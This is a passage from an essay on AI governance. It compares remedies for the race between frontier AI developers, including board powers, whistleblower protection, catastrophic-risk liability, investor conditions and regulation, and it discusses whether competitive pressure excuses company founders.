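If ambition drives the race, a truce would leave the same people in charge, waiting for a chance to break it. The remedy is to keep founders from deciding alone. Stock exchanges could, for example, require special voting rights like Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta to expire after a few years. But founders' control can protect a company from its investors. If Anthropic's founders lost their majority, shareholders who wanted faster growth could outvote them. Giving decisions about dangerous models to a body that does not depend on the company's profits would avoid both problems. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee is an imperfect example, because the Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI.

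A stronger board would help only if it could use its power. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to remove Altman in 2023 but could not keep him out. A board with its own technical staff would depend less on the chief executive for information. It would also need a milder power than dismissal, such as delaying a release for three months, and would have to explain its reasons to employees. In a real multipolar trap, however, independent directors would feel the same pressure from rivals as the chief executive does. A stronger board could also restrain leaders who race because they believe people will die if AI is delayed, though better evidence about the dangers might also change those leaders' minds.

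Whistleblowers can reveal what leaders hide from the board. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it mainly protects people whose job is to manage such risks, so a researcher who trains models might not qualify. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticized the company. Companies can reasonably object that disclosures may give trade secrets to rivals. Letting employees report to a regulator instead of the press would address most of that concern.

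Liability makes owners pay for the damage their company does, but no company could pay for the worst disasters. In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have become disasters. If an AI agent did $50 million of damage in an accident that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion, the company would owe another $1 billion. Requiring insurance would also make the company pay for part of the risk beforehand. A founder who cares more about glory than money might ignore these costs, but his investors would not.

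If investors are responsible for the race, the terms of their funding matter most. They could release money when a company passes outside safety checks instead of when it reaches a sales target. Suppliers of computing power could let a developer postpone payments during a safety delay. A developer could turn to less demanding investors, so cautious investors might face a trap of their own. But few investors can supply tens of billions of dollars, and Amazon and Nvidia could set the same terms for OpenAI and Anthropic without favoring either. A company's directors also have legal duties to its owners, which Holland & Knight lists among the risks of joining a slowdown. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to join one.

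### What helps whatever the cause

| Measure | If competition is a trap | If ambition or belief drives the race | If investors drive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One project in control of all frontier AI** | Ends the race if every state joins | Gives a few leaders enormous power | Removes most of the pressure if it is public |
| **Agreement among companies** | Helps if they can check compliance | Fails if the most determined refuse | Fails if investors still demand growth |
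| **Limits on founders' control** | Do little | Help | May make things worse |
| **Conditions on capital** | Help if rivals face them too | Do little for leaders with their own money | Help |
| **Liability with compulsory insurance** | Helps if it covers all developers | Helps less | Helps |
| **Outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers** | Show who is keeping promises | Expose what leaders hide | Warn investors about risks |
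| **Law with inspections and the power to block models** | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Evaluators and whistleblower protection are useful under every explanation of why developers race, and neither requires a company to fall behind. Governments could require both now without first deciding which explanation is right, but on their own these measures only provide information.

A law that lets an agency block a model restrains a developer whether it races because it is trapped, because it is ambitious or because its investors are impatient. The motive still affects how severe the penalties must be and who will support the law. A fine slightly larger than the gain from cheating is enough to deter a company that cares only about profit, but a founder determined to be first might pay it gladly. Trapped leaders should welcome the law, while ambitious ones will try to weaken it. If the danger turns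 out to be small, the law will delay benefits for little in return, which is a reason to let the agency relax its rules as evidence comes in. The law also can't bind foreign developers that sell nothing where it applies.

### Does a trap excuse the people in it?

An executive who blames Moloch for the race can seem to be saying that nobody is responsible. Ngo sees this as partly an advantage, because mutual blame makes cooperation harder. Carrigan's criticism of Tegmark suggests that this is a problem, because a story about an ancient god can draw attention away from the companies that make the decisions and profit from them.

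In English criminal law, someone who commits a crime because of a serious threat can often plead duress, but not if they chose to join a violent gang and should have foreseen the pressure. Similarly, pressure from rivals may explain what the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did once they were in the AI race, but they exposed themselves to that pressure by choosing to join a race they knew could be dangerous.

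They have a better defense if joining made the race safer. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, hears of a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses the job, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams thought that comparing only the consequences misses something, because each person is specially responsible for what he does himself. But even judged only by consequences, George's case differs from that of an AI company's founder, because George would fill a post that somebody was going to fill anyway and would probably slow the work down, while a founder who starts another company adds a competitor.

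A trapped company still has some choices. If it can't wait six months without falling far behind, it may be able to wait six weeks, and it can always tell the truth about its tests. Its leaders are responsible for the precautions they could have taken without falling far behind, and they share responsibility with their rivals for what they could have done together. In Alexander's example, each fish farmer could have helped write a pact and offered to sign it, even though none could clean the lake alone. Leaders of AI companies who say they are trapped should offer their rivals terms that both sides can check. Governments have less excuse for doing nothing about the race at home, because a legislature such as Congress doesn't have to compete with American AI companies to survive.
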